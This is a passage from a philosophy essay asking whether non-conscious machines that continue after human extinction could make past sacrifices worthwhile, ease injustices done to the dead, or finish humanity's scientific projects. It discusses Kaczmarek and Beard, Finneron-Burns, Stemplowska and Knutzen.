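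The stranger might die before Jeff starts drinking, so the principle requires duties that outlast the people we owe them to, which some philosophers call surviving duties. If you promise a dying man to look after his dog, his right to your help gives you a duty while he is alive. On this view, that duty can still bind you after he dies, even if the dead have no rights.

In both of our futures a disease kills everybody, so neither contains anyone who, like Jeff, chooses to waste something. But Kaczmarek and Beard also hold, in their later reply *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and that it is always better for it to be more worthwhile. So if the machines made past sacrifices more worthwhile, the future with them would be less bad than the one without them, even if the dead gained nothing.

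The machines can't make most sacrifices more worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard have in mind benefits to future people, who have to exist and have lives worth living. Nothing is good for the machines, so they can't take these people's place. Suppose that Jeff had died in a car crash a week after the operation, and that the hospital had kept the donated piece of liver alive in a tank for three hundred years. Nobody would think that this made the stranger's sacrifice more worthwhile. If villagers drowned while building a sea wall so that their descendants could farm behind it, machines that repaired the wall forever would be protecting fields that nobody farmed. The same goes for parents who went hungry to send their children to school, and for nearly everyone else who has given something up for posterity.

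A few sacrifices had a different purpose. An astronomer might ruin her eyesight measuring the positions of stars, knowing that the measurements will be useful only to somebody who repeats them in a thousand years. If the machines repeat them and work out how the stars have moved, nobody benefits, so the case doesn't fit the principle as it stands. But Kaczmarek and Beard also say that recognising some future achievements as great goods can inspire people to make sacrifices. If knowledge is a good of this kind even when nobody consciously has it, the machines have made her sacrifice somewhat more worthwhile.

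### What the beneficiaries must do

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. She also disputes Kaczmarek and Beard's suggestion that people who make sacrifices trust the beneficiaries to get as much value as possible from those sacrifices. Trust, she replies, requires a prior agreement, which we can't have made with our forebears. She thinks my neighbours wouldn't betray my trust if I gave them a million dollars, hoping they would set up a college fund for their children, and they spent it on a new kitchen.

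Kaczmarek and Beard think the neighbours have betrayed a trust, but perhaps with adequate justification, since it may be too much to ask them to give up a kitchen they desperately want. By trust, Kaczmarek and Beard mean only the expectation that other people will try to do what they ought to, so it doesn't require an agreement. They add that what matters is whether the neighbours respond to the reasons the gift gives them. In their view, people who leave unfinished business to others expect those others to respond to moral reasons, and "not to my wishes, dreams and hopes".

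This answers Finneron-Burns fairly well, but it weakens the case for the successor, whose whole purpose is to act on people's wishes. If the stranger had hoped that Jeff would spend his extra years learning the piano, Jeff wouldn't have wasted the liver by becoming a nurse instead. On this account, then, the successor gets credit only for bringing about something good, not for following the wishes of people who made sacrifices.

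Finneron-Burns also looks for the point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile. If the sea wall has already protected enough people to have been worth building, extinction wouldn't change that. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that there is no cut-off. In their view, whether a beneficiary has an obligation depends partly on how much more worthwhile she could make the sacrifice and how great a burden that would be, and partly on whether she would be disposed to bear that burden anyway.

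They now suspect that their principle was too weak, because it covers only sacrifices that make a greater good possible. If someone gives up ten years of life so that a friend can have two, the friend would still seem to wrong him by wasting the two years. Extending the principle to small goods would help the case for the successor a little, since it could probably offer the astronomer only a small good.

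Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence with good lives. They admit the assumption but think few people will end up denying it. We usually say that creating a miserable child is wrong because existence is bad for the child, and it would be arbitrary to deny that existence can also be good for someone. They also point to our gratitude to Stanislav Petrov, who helped avert a nuclear war by disobeying orders during a false alarm. Many people alive today would never have been born if that war had happened, so they can't be better off than they would otherwise have been, yet their gratitude seems appropriate.

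They insist that their argument doesn't require a moral reason to create happy people, because the reason to secure good future lives comes from the past people who made sacrifices for them. Whether existence can benefit anyone makes no difference to the case of a non-conscious successor. If it can't, extinction wastes no such benefits, and if it can, the machines still don't receive them.

### Who could owe anything to the dead

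A duty to someone can survive their death, but after human extinction everyone who owed such a duty is dead too. If you promised a dying friend that you would look after his dog, and a disease then kills you, you haven't broken your promise. Likewise, if humanity goes extinct without a successor, nobody is left to breach duties to the dead. A successor therefore can't make extinction less bad by preventing such breaches.

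The last generation might still have had duties to the dead. A woman who has promised to put flowers on a grave every year can set up a standing order with an automated florist when she learns that she is ill. In the same way, the last people might owe it to the dead to make arrangements for the archives, if they could do so without neglecting one another. If they failed to do so, the plain ending would contain a breach of duty. The woman discharges her duty by placing the order, even though the florist's software doesn't owe anybody flowers. If the successor plays the same role as the software, it doesn't have to be capable of owing anything, and its lack of conscious experience doesn't prevent the last people from meeting their duty through it.

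Whether the machines themselves could have duties depends on what a moral agent is. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's description of moral agents as beings who respond to moral reasons and can "examine the world and decide to do what is best". This description doesn't mention feeling, so a machine might fit it if it could follow an argument that the dead deserve something and change its plans accordingly. But we ordinarily hold people responsible by blaming them and expecting them to feel guilty, and it is hard to see how we could do this with a machine if it has no feelings and nothing we do to it can be bad for it. Companies have legal duties without having feelings of their own, but their directors can feel ashamed or go to prison.

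Kaczmarek and Beard say that nobody can oblige us to accept a greater sacrifice than their own. If the machines can have duties despite not being conscious, this would never limit their duties, because nothing they do is a sacrifice for them. They would apparently have to spend the rest of time making the sacrifices of the dead more worthwhile.

The same fact suggests that the machines have no such duty. Jeff owes the stranger something because he received the liver and benefited from it. The machines exist because of human work, but they don't benefit from existing, so they are more like the surgeon's instruments than the patient. Hoel expects that provably non-conscious AI systems would develop as "helpers and servants". A servant can carry out someone else's duty, but after human extinction everyone who had the duty is dead.

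Even if the machines had duties, that wouldn't necessarily strengthen the case for a successor. Letting the library flood would be a breach of duty that extinction without a successor would not involve, and keeping it dry would only avoid that breach. Creating machines with duties so that they can fulfil them seems as pointless as making extra promises just to keep them.

### People who suffered injustice

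A more promising argument starts from the wrongs people suffered while alive. In *Duties to the Dead*, the political theorist Zofia Stemplowska argues that we can sometimes mitigate an injustice after its victim has died. She believes that the dead can benefit, but she designs her argument not to depend on this.

If someone steals a novelist's manuscript from the publisher and she never finds out, returning it would remove a barrier to her becoming a published novelist. The same is true if she has died in the meantime. Some opportunities even require death, such as Chopin's opportunity to have his heart buried in Warsaw.

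Stemplowska thinks justice must be concerned with people's opportunities to get what they care about, because everybody has to decide for themselves what is valuable, and ignoring what they decide would be disrespectful. Since people care deeply about what happens after they die, she thinks justice should take account of surviving preferences, which are a dead person's preferences about outcomes that can still happen.

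These preferences don't have to concern the person's own life, so the limits of the success theory don't apply. One of her own preferences is for humanity to find out whether John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor burnt the only draft of Thomas Carlyle's history of the French Revolution on purpose. (The machines might settle the question, but humanity still wouldn't know.)

She distinguishes two views of what mitigation requires. On the narrow view, we must address the particular loss that the injustice caused. If a murdered activist was going to give money to a forest fund, we can make the donation for her. On the permissive view, it is enough to improve the victim's position by fulfilling some other surviving preference. A scholarship in a murdered woman's name might count if she had wanted people to notice her, even if she had no interest in universities.

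The machines could plant the forest as well as anybody. On Stemplowska's account, mitigation is whatever reduces the extent of the injustice the victim suffered. The activist wanted a forest, no matter who planted it. The response must focus on the victim's position, and machines could do this by searching the records for people who were robbed or murdered and finding out what they wanted.

Stemplowska treats affirming a victim's moral status as a separate task with a further condition. She says we must act on the victim's wishes at least partly because they were the victim's, not only because we want the same result. The machines act on wishes because people had them, so they may meet even this condition if having a motive doesn't require feeling anything.

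This seems to be the best argument for the successor that doesn't rely on the welfare of the dead. Planting the forest can reduce an injustice even if nobody is alive to enjoy it. Stemplowska also denies that the passage of time in itself weakens a claim, so someone murdered in the eleventh century could have as strong a claim as someone murdered in the twenty-first. She gives priority to living victims mainly because we can do more for them, but after extinction there would be no living victims to prioritize.

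But the argument covers fewer people than it appears to. It does not apply to the mathematician, because a disease, rather than an injustice, stopped her from finishing her proof. Most victims of injustice in history left no record of what they wanted. When we know little about a victim, Stemplowska suggests relying on a preference that she thinks most people share, which is to be remembered. By this she means that people occasionally recall the victim or let a memorial remind them. The machines could maintain such a memorial, but nobody would be left for it to remind.

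She also requires that fulfilling a preference not make a mockery of the value behind it. Suppose someone wants to be an expert at judging how many people are in a seminar room, and he guesses 100 when there are 11. Bringing in another 89 people would make his guess right but wouldn't make him a good judge. Printing the stolen novel on a planet without readers might be a similar mistake, since novelists usually want to be published so that people will read their work.

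Another worry is that finishing someone's project may require their consent. If vandals ruin a fence you spent days painting, and a stranger repaints it while you sleep, you may be annoyed because you might have wanted to finish it yourself. The stranger should wake you and ask. Stemplowska answers that we ask the living because they can change their minds. Since the dead cannot, the goals they had when they died remain theirs. She concedes that as circumstances change, it becomes harder to tell what they would have wanted, and eventually impossible.

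Human extinction would change circumstances so much that it could be hard to tell what the dead would have wanted. Stemplowska describes musicians in Warsaw rehearsing Beethoven's *Ode to Joy* in Hebrew, using a translation begun in the ghetto in defiance of a German ban on Jews performing non-Jewish music. The translators would presumably have been glad to have strangers perform it, but it is much less clear that they would have wanted machines to sing it to an empty hall. She thinks that misjudging such wishes is unlikely to make the injustice worse, which suggests that the machines might as well try.

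Even where mitigation works, it gives only a weak reason to want a successor. Knutzen argues in *Unfinished Business* (2023) that past injustice gives us reasons to commemorate victims and make amends, but no compelling reason to keep the human species going. Publishing a stolen novel, for example, would not be reason enough to found a civilization. But if we are only ranking the two futures, the one in which somebody plants the activist's forest is still better.

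### Projects that nobody finished

Knutzen's subject is an idea the philosopher Jonathan Bennett put forward in 1978. Bennett didn't think that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he still hoped that humanity would continue. He wrote that humanity's story had been exciting and included long-term endeavours "that aren't yet complete", and that it would be a shame if it stopped soon. He regarded this as a personal preference and didn't claim that other people had to share it.

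Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's feeling into a reason. He thinks that some human projects have goals, and that it is good to reach those goals or get closer to them. He calls this progress-value and contrasts it with perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, which he finds in Scheffler's view that we are attached to a form of life and want it to last. Knutzen's view shares a name with Kaczmarek and Beard's principle, but it has nothing to do with sacrifice, and he is sceptical that our debts to past people explain why extinction would be bad.

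On this account, art has at most perpetuation-value, because it has no goal to reach. Science does have a goal, the systematic comprehension of nature. Knutzen adds that the goal has to be worth reaching on independent grounds, just as a climber has no reason to continue to the top merely because she has started.

Knutzen compares such projects to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. Only the last runner crosses the finishing line, but the whole team wins, including the members who have died. His case doesn't rest on the achievement theorists' view that the win affects how well the dead runners' lives went. He thinks it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about our own share in humanity's achievements. Someone who contributed nothing to science can still hope that others will complete it.

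Knutzen writes that future human beings carry the baton forward, and that it doesn't matter which particular human beings they are. He doesn't ask whether a machine could run the last leg, and nothing in his argument explains why the runners must be human. The image of a race might suggest a reason, since a relay team doesn't win if a motorbike carries its baton over the line, but many projects aren't like races. If a search party is looking for a lost child and a dog finds her, the search has succeeded, and nobody minds that the dog didn't know why people were looking for her.

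Whether science is more like the race or the search depends on what understanding is. The laws of nature hold whether or not anybody discovers them, so the goal must be for someone or something to understand them. If understanding is the ability to explain, predict and answer questions, the machines could achieve that goal. If it also includes the experience of seeing why something is true, they can write down the final theory, but nobody will understand it. The way we ordinarily use the word doesn't settle this, because in people the ability and the experience nearly always go together.

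Knutzen himself raises a worry that is even more pressing here. Suppose people form a long chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it from there and the participants get nothing out of it. He agrees that this would be pointless. The worry is that scientific progress is no different if it doesn't have to make anyone better off.

Knutzen replies that science is a collective achievement organised around a genuine value, that taking part in it gives meaning to individual lives, and that people can identify with it. He also thinks the objection simply assumes that only welfare matters. He thinks it would be meaningful for future people to find a unified theory of all physical forces or learn how common intelligent life is, even if scientific progress left them exactly as well off as they would have been without it.

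That thought experiment keeps people's welfare constant but still includes people. Much of Knutzen's reply fails for a non-conscious successor. Taking part in science gives no meaning to a machine's life if nothing is good or bad for the machine and nothing feels important to it. Nobody is left to identify with the work either, although people alive today can do so in advance. That leaves the value of the goal and an achievement that the machines share with the humans who started the project.

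In a note, Knutzen considers whether a collective process can be meaningful only if enough of the participants find it so. If so, it matters how much of the work the machines do. A theory that physicists had nearly completed before the disease struck might need only one more calculation, and almost everyone who worked on it would have cared about it. If machines spent a million years on a science that people had barely begun, nearly all the participants would not care about it, and the work would look much more like the chain of lights.

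Progress-value at least avoids the absurd result about the clockmaker, whose life seemed to improve every time a machine wound his clock. A goal's value is limited because there is no more progress to make once it is reached. Knutzen accepts that if humanity completed all its worthwhile projects, his view would give no reason to regret its extinction. By the same reasoning, the machines could switch themselves off after the last discovery and no progress-value would be lost.

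### Science, art and justice without experience

Bennett's idea resembles a view that Parfit describes at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. Some people think the mere sum of happiness has little value. They care most about what Henry Sidgwick called the ideal goods: the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. They think extinction would be extremely bad because the highest achievements in these areas are still to come. On this view, if the machines could produce some of those achievements, their future would be better than the plain ending, even if no past person had ever wished for them.

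The machines could contribute least to moral progress. They would commit no injustices against one another, but only because they, like other non-conscious objects, could not be wronged.

The value of the successor's art is more doubtful. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Johann Frick includes the ability to appreciate art, as well as to produce it, among the things that are special about humanity. Hoel expects the gap between conscious people and non-conscious AI systems to extend to art and meaning. The machines could still compose string quartets that a human critic would have admired, and perhaps a well-made quartet has some value even if nobody hears it. The case for the successor is strongest in the sciences, if it can understand nature in the sense that matters.

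Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that spreads across the Earth and takes away everyone's ability to reason. People survive, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. She argues that those who care only about the ideal goods shouldn't prefer this to extinction, since human achievement ends either way.

The infected people might also live contentedly with their families, while machines complete physics on an empty planet. If the machines' physics counts as an ideal good, someone who cares only about such goods must prefer the planet with the machines. Almost everybody else would choose the families. This is good evidence that achievements without experience matter much less than contented people do. It doesn't settle whether such achievements are better than nothing, and the weak claim requires only that they are.

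A defender of the successor might appeal to the value of reasoning itself rather than its results. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, examines the view that postponing extinction matters because it ensures that rational activity continues. If reasoning doesn't have to be conscious, the successor could supply a great deal of it. But Clifton thinks the view faces stronger versions of the objections to utilitarianism. Critics of utilitarianism say that we have reason to make people happy, but no reason to create happy people. Clifton says that we likewise have reason to make people rational, but no reason to create rational people.

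His point seems even harder to resist when the reasoners are machines. We want a machine that controls a bridge to reason well, but it doesn't follow that another trillion machines playing faultless chess against one another would make the universe better. Clifton also complains that utilitarians can't explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopia but not a dystopia, since a large enough dystopia might contain more happiness. It might also contain more reasoning, so the same objection seems to apply to valuing reasoning for its own sake.

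Other critics would reject both the ideal goods and rational activity as sources of value. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, opposes views on which humanity itself has value beyond the welfare of future lives. If only future welfare counts, then after the last human dies, a future with the machines has no more value than one without them.

Finneron-Burns reports that Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and that Ord would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agents that we gave rise to. The successor might qualify under either definition, in which case humanity would not have died out. But changing what we call the machines can't add value to what they do. Derek Shiller argues that we should engineer our own extinction to make way for artificial beings because they would have much better lives than ours, but this reason doesn't apply to machines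 without experience.

Finneron-Burns herself takes the opposite view. She imagines conscious machines that make discoveries and flourish, perhaps for longer than people can, and still concludes that it is "no better for intelligent life to continue with no humans" than for humanity to go extinct. Following Bernard Williams, she suggests that it matters to us which species does science because we feel kinship with our own kind, though it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos.

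Kinship can explain why we would rather that people did these things, but not why a planet full of flourishing robots would be no better than bare rock. Most people who weren't already committed to her definition of humanity would probably say that it was better. Her conclusion is much easier to accept when the machines feel nothing, because then none of them flourishes. Anyone who disagrees has to point to the value of a completed physics that nobody consciously understands, or of a forest that the machines planted because the woman who wanted it was murdered.
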